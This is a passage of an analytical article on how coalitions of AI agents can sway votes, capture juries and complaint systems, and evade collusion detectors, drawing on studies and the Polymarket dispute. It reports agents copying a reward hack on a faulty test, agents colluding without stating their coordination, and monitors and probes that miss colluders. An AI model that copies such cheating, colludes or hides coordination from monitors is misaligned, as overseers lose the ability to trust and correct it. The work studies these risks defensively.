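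A group too large to agree completely can still form a bloc that wins a vote, even when neither option is better. Under the formula, any force above 1 gives one option a lasting lead. At *β* = 1.5, a large group settles at about 93% to 7%.

The main prompt called the other agents "your friends", which may have encouraged agreement, although the more advanced models behaved much the same under other wordings. The bigger limitation is that nothing was at stake. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo's caution that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place" for cooperation.

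Agents also follow majorities that are plainly wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models were always right when they answered alone, but when told that a group had chosen the wrong line, they often chose it too, especially if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots".

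### Committed minorities

A group that has settled on one option can still switch to another if some members refuse to go along. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name, which was a single letter. Both agents gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds. Groups soon settled on one name, although no agent knew it belonged to a group.

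The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, and counted how many it took to get the others to switch to it. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Among the AI agents, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used.

The range is wide because models keep some names more readily than others. Agents using what the researchers call a "weak" name were more likely to try the alternative, so a small push was enough to make them switch. In one case, a group of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned its weak name without any push. A coalition's strength therefore depends heavily on whether it is pushing for something the model already tends to choose, and citing a single tipping point for AI agents would be misleading.

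These agents had a reason to match their partners, which voters usually don't have, and arbitrary letters are easier to give up than a considered opinion. But *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a similar effect on political and ethical questions. Agents that hold an acceptable view alone can settle on an unacceptable one as a group, and in some cases a committed minority of under 10% was enough to cause this.

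### One agent that hears several others

In many systems, one agent makes the decision after consulting others. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (April 2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues gave such an agent the opinions of five peers on questions with known answers. Some of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer.

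Most models withstood one or two advisers who opposed the right answer, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five did. When all five did, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. The deciding agent therefore added little protection beyond a majority vote among its advisers. Accuracy also fell when a single opponent wrote a longer argument, and more capable opponents were more persuasive.

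Most of the models in this study were small or are now old, though a model trained to reason at length before answering was similarly vulnerable.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Rule-breaking can spread in the same way as opinions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) describes 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on one OpenAI model. The agents worked on a programming problem with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat every time.

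The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain the whole rise, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, without seeing anyone cheat.

On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The 30% figure is therefore not a general rate, since cheating can spread widely on one task and not occur on another, even with the same model and the same kind of network. Behavior also varies by model. In Vaid's tests with small teams, nearly all agents running the model used in the networks copied a cheat that the team's record marked as accepted. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test every time.

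### Why the first votes matter

When agents copy one another, a coalition may need to win over only the first few voters. Suppose 101 agents vote one after another in the open. The first 11 judge for themselves, and the other 90 copy whichever option is ahead. Six of the first 11 votes then settle the result. If everyone voted independently, a coalition would need 51 votes to be certain of winning. As Penrose calculated, a bloc can often win a close vote with far fewer, and copying reduces the number further.

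Each of the last 90 agents still does better by following the majority of the first 11, which is right 75% of the time, than by relying on its own judgment, which is right 60% of the time. But the group is also right only 75% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if every agent voted independently, because the last 90 votes add no information.

Real agents don't copy this rigidly, and early votes count for less in some large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated the matching game with pairs of words in groups of different sizes in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In small groups, chance swings in the first rounds often decided which word won. Above a threshold size, the model's own leaning decided the winner, and every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000,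 depending on the model and the words. Above it, a coalition would have to do more than win a few early rounds to overcome the model's leaning, but might not have to do anything if it wanted the word the model already favored.

Following the majority spreads correct answers as well as wrong ones. When all five peers in the experiment by Ko and colleagues were honest, the deciding agent was generally as accurate as it was alone, or slightly more accurate. An honest minority can also influence the group. Vaid planted 64 honest agents in each network, a quarter of its members. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% where these agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, compared with 30% where they stayed silent.

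## Can a coalition turn flagging and juries against honest members?

Honest agents reduced cheating in Vaid's networks by posting warnings, but other agents could ignore them. Many groups go further and punish agents that members report for cheating. A coalition that controls the decisions on these reports can use the same procedure to punish innocent members.

### From a report to a penalty

Suppose a group of agents shares a code library, and one member accuses another, Ada, of adding code that fakes its test results. The case goes through four steps.

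| Step | What should happen | What a coalition gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A member accuses Ada | It can accuse honest members and stay silent about its own |
| Evidence | Somebody looks up what Ada did in the log | It can delete its own acts, or confirm acts that never took place |
| Verdict | A jury or judge decides whether Ada broke a rule | It can convict honest members and acquit its own |
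| Sanction | Ada pays a fine, or loses her place in the group | Its opponents lose money, votes or seats on later juries |

False reports do little damage while honest members control the evidence and the verdict, because the judge dismisses them. Once a coalition controls the verdict, the rules that protected honest members start to work against them. For example, many procedures penalise malicious accusations, and a coalition that decides which accusations are malicious can penalise anyone who reports it.

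The harm also depends on how severe the sanctions are. A coalition gains very little by capturing a forum where members can only issue warnings, but capturing a jury that can expel members lets it choose who remains in the group.

### Polymarket, 2025: a vote on what happened

People have already fought over a procedure like this at Polymarket, a website where users bet on events with cryptocurrency. Each market has a written question and a rule for settling it. When users disagree about the answer, holders of a token called UMA decide by vote, with one vote per token. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes this arrangement as still in use in autumn 2026.

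The process begins when someone puts down a deposit and proposes an answer. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Those go to the token holders, who submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards. A result takes 48 to 96 hours, and holders who voted for the wrong answer lose some of their tokens.

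UMA has no separate source of truth, so the "wrong" answer is simply the one that lost. The penalty works if voters expect one another to be honest. Each then votes for the truth because it is the obvious answer for the others to choose. But suppose a voter thinks the true answer will win with probability *q*, and the penalty for being on the losing side is *s*. The expected losses are

(1 − *q*)*s* for a true vote, and *qs* for a false one

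A voter who cares only about tokens should therefore vote for the truth if *q* is above ½ and against it if *q* is below ½. The size of the penalty doesn't change that choice. If *q* is 0.4 and the penalty is 10 tokens, voting for the truth loses 6 tokens on average and voting against it loses 4. Doubling the penalty doubles the advantage of joining the side that seems likely to win, from 2 tokens to 4.

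*SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, a survey from October 2025, raises the concern that if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, others may be afraid to vote for the right one. Sealed ballots reduce the problem, but a large holder can still announce its choice.

The survey's example is a market, with about $7 million in bets, on whether Ukraine would agree before April 2025 to a mineral deal proposed by US President Donald Trump. The two sides had not reached an agreement, but the market settled on "yes", and the token holders' vote upheld that answer. People who had bet on "no" lost their money. Under UMA's rules, token holders who voted "no" would also have lost tokens.

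ForkLog traced the best-known figures to a post on 26 March 2025 by Wu Blockchain, the news account of the journalist Colin Wu. According to the post, one large holder cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all the votes, through three accounts and profited from the false result. Confirming the profit would require linking those accounts to bets on "yes". The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* (2026) says the holder controlled about a quarter of UMA's voting power. That is a larger claim than a quarter of the votes cast, since many holders don't vote. The Block says only that the holder "allegedly" forced the outcome.

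A quarter of the votes could not have decided the result alone. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the total, holders cast about 20 million votes. The 2025 survey puts the threshold for passing at 65%. If that applied in March, "yes" needed about 13 million votes, including at least 8 million of the 15 million cast by other accounts. Even a simple majority would have required about 5 million votes from other accounts. Those voters may have belonged to a coalition, followed the large holder to avoid the penalty, or believed that "yes" was right.

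Polymarket admitted that the market had settled "against the expectations of our users". According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, the company also called the situation unprecedented and said it was in talks with UMA's team, but refused refunds because, it said, this was not a market failure. In other words, the procedure had worked as written. Compound's defenders could have made the same argument about Proposal 289, but that argument doesn't settle whether the winners used the procedure against its purpose.

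In October 2025, a small group of holders could still decide such disputes. The five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held over 65%, enough to pass any answer if their owners agreed. One person can own several wallets, so there may be fewer owners than wallets. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) lists low participation as a second risk.

UMA's designers tried to prevent this by making the tokens needed to corrupt a vote cost more than anyone could gain from corrupting it. But holders who already have enough tokens don't need to buy more, and the amount at stake varies between markets. The 2025 survey adds that a successful attack may lower the token's price, which would make the next attack cheaper.

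Voters can dispute a verdict even when no coalition has captured the vote. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck in a dispute about the word "permanent". Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, explained that the question required a "permanent" peace and the parties had reached an interim agreement. Honest voters could disagree about whether that counted. The same ambiguity would help a coalition with money on one side, since its members could defend their votes as a reading of the rule.

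### DeepMind's juries of agents

In *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper posted on 4 December 2026, Google DeepMind tested what happens when AI agents judge and punish one another. EconoTimes reported the results. One hundred agents, most running on the Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and kept their proofs in a shared library. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

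The agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets software check every step. A proof can pass this check and still be worthless, for instance if its author added the conclusion as an assumption. In a shared library, other agents may then build on the false result.

| | With governance tools | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent proofs | The agents retracted all of them | 44–50% of all proofs |
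| Dishonest agents | The group expelled all of them | They stayed |
| Honest agents | None received a sanction | No sanctions existed |

The agents caught every fraud, although DeepMind had not specifically told them to monitor one another. This is stronger evidence for self-policing than the simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents*, where victims reported at most about a third of crimes. The difference may be partly because any agent that suspects a proof can re-examine it, whereas a theft leaves only a log entry or a witness.

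The system failed when a dishonest coalition made up around half of its agents. The coalition could take over the peer juries, which decided on sanctions, and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries resisted takeover better, as did "police" juries, made up of agents designated for that job.

A coalition with half the pool controls half of all randomly drawn juries, but expulsions make this balance unstable. Suppose a coalition has 50 of 100 agents, every case goes to five jurors drawn at random, and members always vote with their own side.

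| Honest agents expelled so far | Coalition's share of the remaining agents | Chance that it controls the next jury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 56% | 61% |
| 25 | 67% | 80% |
| 40 | 83% | 97% |

Each honest agent that the coalition expels is one fewer potential juror against it. But if honest juries expel ten coalition members first, the coalition's share falls to 44% and its chance of controlling the next jury falls to 39%. When the two sides are nearly equal, luck in the first few cases can decide which one eventually controls the group. A coalition that starts well below half will usually shrink as the cases go on, which fits the finding that governance worked well without a large bloc.

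The experiment can't locate the tipping point precisely, because it spread a little over 200 simulations across 37 conditions, or about five or six runs each on average. It also doesn't show whether half of a group of agents would turn dishonest together, only what a coalition of that size can do once it exists. Agents built on one model make correlated errors, which is a reason not to treat such a coalition as impossible.

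A majority can also expel an honest member for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a shortage of resources. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents shared a resource and could vote to exile one of the group. At one supply level, the resource could just support all five. At a harsher level it could not, and the whole group could survive only by using savings from earlier rounds. Agents did sacrifice peers, and sometimes themselves, while voicing ethical concern about it. Savings made them far less willing to exile anyone.

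### Reports, proof and revenge in a simulated town

A jury needs evidence, and the agents who supply it take a risk. *Guardrails Between Agents*, published in November 2026 by David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin of the company CoordX, measured both in a town of ten agents. The agents could work, talk, vote and propose rules. They could also punch, intimidate or steal from each other, and burn each other's buildings.

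In the first of the paper's four studies, a record alone did not clearly reduce crime. When the software signed and stored every action but nobody used the record, the town averaged 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without signatures, but the counts varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much. When the software checked each action first and refused the four criminal ones, there were no crimes.

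The second and third studies let crimes happen and punished them afterwards. In one version, a report succeeded with a probability copied from police statistics in the Australian state of New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, the software looked for the crime in the signed record. The table gives totals for five runs of each version. The runs lasted three simulated days in the second study and two in the third, so the two studies' crime counts are not comparable.

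| Where agents could report | How the system proved a report | Crimes | Reports | Proven | Crimes against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station only | Witnesses | 267 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Police station only | Signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Anywhere | Witnesses | 154 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| Anywhere | Signed record | 118 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

In the second study, most crimes had no consequences because few victims walked to the police station to report them. Both versions had more crimes than the 191 in a town with no enforcement. When agents could report from anywhere, reports rose to about a third of the number of crimes. The signed record then proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% with witnesses. The three reports it did not prove matched no crime, so a reliable record also protects the accused.

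Intimidation was still profitable. The researchers calculated that each act gained the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its wages, while a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was about 69 points. To make intimidation unprofitable, victims would have had to report more than 38% of cases. With witnesses, who proved fewer than half of such reports, the threshold would have been 78%.

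Punishing the offender hardly mattered in any case. In the third study, an agent named Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes with witnesses and 11 with the signed record. The record may have deterred them, but so may being told in their instructions that the system would always prove a reported crime.

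The researchers describe the crimes against reporters as retribution, but the counts alone don't establish that. Anchor had only nine other agents to attack, so it would have hit some reporters by chance, and the study does not compare the reporters with agents who never reported anyone. Either way, reporters are at risk in a system where an offender learns who accused it and remains free to act.

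### A host that keeps a false record

In those studies, one honest program checked every action, kept the log and judged every report. The fourth study had no such program. The researchers divided the ten agents at random among three organisations. Organisation C got Anchor and three other agents, and A and B got three each. The software was supposed to refuse all criminal actions, and any that got through could lead to a report and a sanction.

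The study compared two ways of running the town. In the first, C acted as host, checking every action, holding the only log and judging every report. In the second, which used CoordX's own protocol, each organisation checked every action and kept its own copy of the record. An action went ahead only if every organisation except the acting agent's accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's found the crime in the record.

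The researchers ran each version with an honest C and with a dishonest one. The dishonest C did three things:

- It let its own agents commit crimes.
- It deleted those crimes from its log.
- Every four simulated hours, it had one of its agents falsely accuse a random agent of A or B of intimidation.

There were 11 false reports in each run of two simulated days, and so 55 in the five runs of each dishonest version.

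| Version | Crimes by C's agents | Attempted crimes refused | False reports upheld | Sanctions on innocent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts, honestly | 0 | 69 | None made | 0 |
| C hosts, dishonestly | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 | 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | None made | 0 |
| Shared record, C dishonest | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 | 0 |

An honest host protected everyone as well as the shared record did. Under the dishonest host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints about C's agents, including 15 from inside C. The host upheld none of these complaints but upheld all of its own false reports. With the shared record, C claimed 79 times that a criminal action by one of its agents was acceptable, and A and B rejected the claim each time.

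The researchers scripted the dishonesty in these results, so no AI agent chose to frame anyone. Given the script, the rules guaranteed the outcome, and the researchers listed it in advance as a check that the software worked. The results show how a host can use reports against honest members, but not how often a host would do so.

The honest agents of A and B kept reporting and did not retaliate, although Hyland-Wood and his colleagues had predicted that they would either stop reporting once they saw that reports had no effect or strike back. These agents suffered 11 crimes on the first day and 21 on the second, and their complaints rose from 3 to 24. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest. No agent proposed removing a member of C, although the town's rules allowed it.

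The agents may have kept filing complaints because their instructions, which were the same in every version, said that the software refused crimes and proved reports from the record. This was false under the dishonest host, but the agents had no reason to suspect the host except their own experience over two simulated days. An agent that had heard the host might cheat could behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a group should not count on its agents to notice by themselves that the complaints procedure has failed.

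The evidence has other limits. Every agent ran on Grok 4.20, which the researchers deliberately chose as a hard case. Each version had only five runs, and one agent committed all the crimes. The agents could not attack the protocol itself. The three researchers also have a stake in the result, since two designed the protocol and all three designed the rules that run on it. However, they registered their predictions before each study, reported every run, and published the code and data.

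The study compared CoordX's protocol with a single host. Other ways for several parties to keep and check the same record might have done as well. The study also tested only one dishonest organisation out of three. It did not test two that lie for each other, the most important case for coalitions, because a verdict against an agent of the third organisation would then depend entirely on their word.

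### Capturing the judges or the record

DeepMind's coalition and CoordX's dishonest host both got innocent agents punished, but they took control at different steps.

| | Peer juries (DeepMind) | Dishonest host (CoordX) |
|---|---|---|
| What the dishonest side controlled | Enough jurors to decide cases | The only log, and the judgment of reports |
| Its size | Around half of 100 agents | One organisation of three, with 4 of 10 agents |
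| Why innocent agents lost | Jurors voted against them | The host confirmed crimes that had not happened |
| What resisted it | Independent or "police" juries | A record that every organisation checked |

The host needed far fewer allies than a coalition needs to capture juries. A coalition has to win a majority on each new jury, and it loses some cases even when its members make up half of the pool. A host needs no majority, because its position lets it control the outcome of every case. It can also destroy the evidence that would expose it, whereas a captured jury may leave an intact record that contradicts its verdicts. For instance, an outsider could still have checked the fraudulent proofs in DeepMind's library.

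Protecting honest members takes both independent jurors and a reliable record. Independent jurors who consult a falsified log will convict innocent agents in good faith, and jurors can ignore even a reliable record. UMA's votes were on a public blockchain, and nobody needed to falsify them for the Ukraine market to settle on "yes".

A group doesn't need jurors if a record can settle every case. In the simulated town, the software only had to check whether an agent had used one of four forbidden actions. It is harder for a program to decide whether a review was unfair, whether an interim agreement counts as permanent peace, or whether a message misled the agent who read it. Hyland-Wood and his colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not judge what a permitted message means. Agents could mislead one another, or agree to act together against a third, using only permitted actions. The researchers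 did not measure how often this happened.

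## Can a coalition be told apart from honest agreement?

Members who collude may never take a forbidden action that a program could find in a log. They may only bid, vote or score alike, as honest people with shared expertise or interests also do. Two investors with similar holdings, for instance, tend to vote the same way. A detector therefore can't rely on similarity alone and has to find something that colluders do and honest members don't.

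### Looking for rings in the bids

*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a conference could find reviewer rings using only its bids and its list of authors. It uses two datasets and assumes that neither contains collusion.

| | AAMAS | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | Real, from a 2021 conference on AI agents | Synthetic, modelled on a 2016 machine-learning conference |
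| Papers | 526 | 2,446 |
| Reviewers | 596 | 2,483 |
| Reviewers who were also authors | 398 | 984 |

They first measured how densely honest groups bid on their own members' papers. In a group of four, each member can bid on the work of three others, which makes 12 possible links. If nine exist, the density is 75%. The S2ORC data contained many groups of four honest reviewers who had bid on every paper they could within the group, so a ring of four that did the same would not stand out.

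The researchers then planted rings by picking authors at random and adding bids between them until the group reached a chosen density. They ran several existing programs that search for unusually dense groups, including one that had caught fake followers on Twitter and another designed to find fake product reviews. In the AAMAS data, the best programs reliably found rings of 20 or more with a density of at least 80%. They did much worse on smaller rings. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best program's list overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so if a program lists ten people and five of them belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

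This ring was unusual because no ten honest reviewers in the data had bid on one another so completely. But the programs were not given a group size to look for, so they had to compare ten people with every possible link against much larger groups with fewer links per pair, and one program consistently returned far too many people.

Rings that escaped detection still got many of the assignments they wanted. In the AAMAS data, undetected colluders were able to review up to 30% of their partners' papers, and up to 54% of colluders had at least one paper reviewed by a partner. In the S2ORC data, the figures were 24% and 35%.

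The study doesn't prove that bids can never expose a ring. Colluders may have withheld their bids from the AAMAS data, and the researchers had to guess who wrote each paper from declared conflicts of interest. The programs also didn't use data on how well each paper matched a reviewer's past work. That information might expose a ring of people from unrelated fields but would not help against rings like those in CABAL, whose members shared expertise.

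### Removing a group and counting again

Scores are another kind of evidence, because they show what reviewers did with their assignments. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an idea from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which the organiser works out what would have happened without a given bidder and charges that bidder for the loss its presence caused the others. The paper's method removes all the reviews by a suspected group and recalculates which papers the conference would have accepted.

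Suppose a paper gets a 9 from the author's partner and a 5 from each of two honest reviewers. Its average is 6.3, so it gets in if the cutoff is 6. Without the partner's review, the average is 5 and the paper fails. The method makes three measurements for the whole group:

- the number of accepted papers that the group's members lose when their reviews are removed, as a share of all accepted papers;
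- the total rise in the average scores of other people's papers;
- the disagreement among reviewers of the group's own papers, with all reviews included.

It repeats each measurement on 200 random groups of the same size. It flags the suspected group if at most one of them scores as high, which is meant to limit false alarms to 1%.

Rabinovitz and colleagues planted rings in data from the ICLR 2021 conference (2,594 papers and 10,022 reviews) and in a smaller set from a peer-review experiment. Some rings gave partners very high scores and rivals very low ones, while others shifted scores only slightly or targeted borderline papers. When the researchers specified the suspects, the three measurements together detected rings of about 20 members almost every time in the ICLR data. The measurements complement one another. The second, for example, can't detect a ring that promotes its own papers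 and scores everyone else's honestly.

Organisers usually don't know whom to suspect. In that case, the method sorts reviewers into clusters by research keywords and email domains. It then adds or removes one person at a time to make the group look as suspicious as possible. It does this separately for each measurement and combines the three resulting groups into lists. The table gives results for rings that used the most blatant strategy.

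| | Wide list | Strict list |
|---|---|---|
| Who is on it | Anyone in at least one of the three groups | Anyone in at least two |
| Share of the ring it finds | About 80% | About 20% |
| Share of the list that is guilty | About 55% | Over 90% for larger rings |

The wide list had about 150 names even when the ring was small. If a ring has ten members, at least 140 of those 150 people are innocent.

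The method also needs most reviewers to be honest, because it looks for reviewers who depart from the norm, and a ring with about half of the reviewers sets the norm. Even a much smaller ring can dominate the reviews of its own papers. In the smaller data set, this left so few honest scores to contrast with the ring's that the third measurement never worked.

A more basic problem is the comparison with random groups. The 1% limit applies only to honest groups that behave like random ones, and a school of thought doesn't. Its members may sincerely rate one another's work more highly than outsiders do, so fewer of their papers would be accepted if their reviews were removed. ICLR doesn't publish who reviewed which paper, so the researchers matched reviewers to papers at random. This broke up any honest communities in the data, so the false-alarm rate they measured doesn't show how often the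 method would wrongly flag such a community.

### Measuring blocs in a DAO

In a DAO, the usual measures of concentration look at how many coins each wallet holds. They miss a holder who spreads coins over many wallets, and separate holders who always vote together. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, group wallets with aligned interests into blocs before measuring how evenly the blocs share the coins. If *pᵢ* is the share of coins held by bloc *i*, two of the measures they use are

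min-entropy = −log₂(largest *pᵢ*)

Shannon entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Min-entropy and Shannon entropy are both higher when the coins are spread more evenly. Min-entropy depends only on the largest bloc, while Shannon entropy depends on all of them. Suppose ten wallets each hold 10% of the coins. Five always vote the same way, three never vote, and two vote independently.

| How the wallets are grouped | Shares of the blocs | Min-entropy | Shannon entropy |
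|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Ten of 10% | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| The five that vote alike form a bloc | 50% and five of 10% | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| The three that never vote form another | 50%, 30% and two of 10% | 1.00 | 1.69 |

The DAO looks perfectly decentralised before grouping, but afterwards one bloc holds half of the coins. The entropy is the same whether the five wallets belong to one person, to a secret coalition, or to five strangers who want the same thing. The three that never vote also count as a bloc, although they have agreed on nothing.

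Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from past votes. To check the estimate, they compared Uniswap's informal polls with its binding votes. Members use the polls to settle disagreements, so the binding votes should show larger blocs. As expected, min-entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which means the largest bloc grew from about 58% of the coins to 63%. But the agreement that the measure detected in this test was agreement members had reached openly. The measure also requires a voting history, which a wallet filled two days before the deadline, like the one at BonkDAO, may not have.

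A DAO can find out how close it is to control by a few interests without knowing why the votes match, but it needs to know why if it wants to punish somebody for colluding.

### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

Suppose 100 of a conference's 10,000 reviewers collude, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the honest reviewers. It flags 90 colluders and 198 of the 9,900 honest reviewers, so only 31% of the 288 reviewers it flags are colluding.

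The share depends heavily on how common collusion is.

| Colluders among 10,000 reviewers | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |

Nobody knows how common reviewer rings are, so organisers can't tell which row applies to them. If the middle row applies, automatically suspending everyone flagged would punish more than two innocent people for each guilty one. For 90% of flagged people to be guilty, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of honest reviewers, a twentieth of its actual rate.

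Using the detector repeatedly adds to the harm. If its errors are independent, an honest reviewer has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once over ten conferences, and an honest AI agent has an 87% chance over 100 votes.

If a second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it flags 81 of the 90 colluders and only about four of the 198 innocent people, so 95% of those who fail both checks are guilty. But if both checks react to shared expertise, the second will flag many of the same honest specialists. It therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as messages or payments. Jecmen and colleagues advise conferences to carry out a thorough manual investigation before acting against a suspected ring.

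False alarms are even more likely when a detector searches for groups. Ten thousand reviewers form about 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would flag about 500,000. Rabinovitz and colleagues allow for this in their blind search by comparing the final group with the most extreme of many random groups.

### What is easier with AI agents

Investigators rarely see the private messages of a human collusion ring. An owner of AI agents can record every message and action, which makes an investigation easier but doesn't guarantee the right conclusion.

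Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the public logs of a German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models, passed one another answers to timed research tasks. Murtuza first examined edits made to the same page at around the same time and found highly significant coordination between agents. The result was worthless because the test included only pairs of edits by different agents, so no other result was possible.

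The corrected test covered 27,162 pairs of edits, including pairs made by a single agent. In 89% of the pairs, the two edits came from different agents. This was less than chance would predict, mainly because single agents often edited a page several times in a row. Yet the agents were clearly working together, which the text of the edits revealed and their timing did not. About 32% of all edits contained terms the agents used for relaying information, such as "relay" and "cohort". With full logs, Murtuza could find the error and check the posts themselves, whereas a published summary of the first test would have given readers a false result.

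Researchers can also repeat an agent's decision with one thing changed, such as its partner. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes experiments that do this by restarting agents from saved histories. Suppose an agent, Ada, approves faulty work by another agent, Ben. If Ada also approves the same work when it comes from a stranger, it may have missed the fault, but if it approves the work only when it comes from Ben, favouritism is more likely. A human reviewer would remember the first case, but researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as necessary. They need to do so several times because an agent's answers can vary by chance.

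### What is harder with AI agents

Matching votes are weaker evidence of a deal when the agents share a model, since such agents tend to make the same mistakes without communicating. Repeated trials in which each copy judges a proposal alone can show how much agreement to expect. If nine out of ten copies accept the proposal in those trials, a nine-to-one vote in favor on a panel of ten copies is no sign of collusion.

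What agents write does not reliably show what they do. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned to collude but didn't gain from it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), words and actions matched. Agents in a bluffing game promised not to challenge their partners in nearly three quarters of their private messages, and their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%. Agents can also collude without discussing it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that in one set of 229 cases of collusion, the agents put their coordination into words in only two.

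*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a monitor can tell colluders from honest agents. Mohsin and Rahman simulated 2,500 committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a case for four rounds and then chose between two options. In 1,000 committees, some agents had secret instructions to push the option that the evidence did not support. Other committees contained honest agents that resembled colluders because they coordinated in private for a good reason, openly preferred the weaker option, or received the secret instructions but refused to follow them.

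A rule that flagged any vote for the weaker option worked almost perfectly, but it could be applied only after the vote. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for that option during the discussion. Even a program given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%.

Mohsin and Rahman then tried probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity. Their best probe caught 86% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, but it was mostly detecting the secret instructions. With the instructions present, it ranked the colluder higher in nearly 100% of comparisons between a colluder and an agent that had refused. When they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing, the figure fell to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe also flagged 59% of the committees in which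 agents had the instructions but neither made a private deal nor voted for the weaker option. An earlier kind of detector, which looks for unusual internal activity, did worse. The researchers' version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of the agents that had refused to collude.

To detect the decision to join, they trained another probe on agents that had all received the same invitation and could accept or decline. It caught 45% of attempts, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If 100 out of 10,000 committees contained colluders, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 99, so 31% of its flags would be right, the same share as in the reviewer example. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, because it responded more to private agreement than to a hidden aim. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access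 to closed models don't provide.

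## Which rules make capture harder, and what do they cost?

A detector gives organisers a list of suspects, many of whom may be innocent. Other remedies are meant to make a coalition's plan fail even if nobody discovers it. Each of these works against some kinds of coalition but does little against others.

| Remedy | Blocs it hinders | Blocs it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delays, higher quorums and vetoes | Sudden blocs of bought or borrowed votes | A bloc that controls the veto |
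| Random assignment of reviewers | Coalitions that trade reviews | Coalitions that form after the assignment |
| Impartial selection (nobody's vote affects their own chances) | None, only single members who vote tactically | Two members who trade votes |
| Identity checks | One owner with many accounts | Real voters who collude or sell their votes |
| Secret ballots | Bought votes | Partners who trust one another |
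| Mixed models | Copies that make the same mistakes | Agents that collude on purpose |

### Delays and quorums

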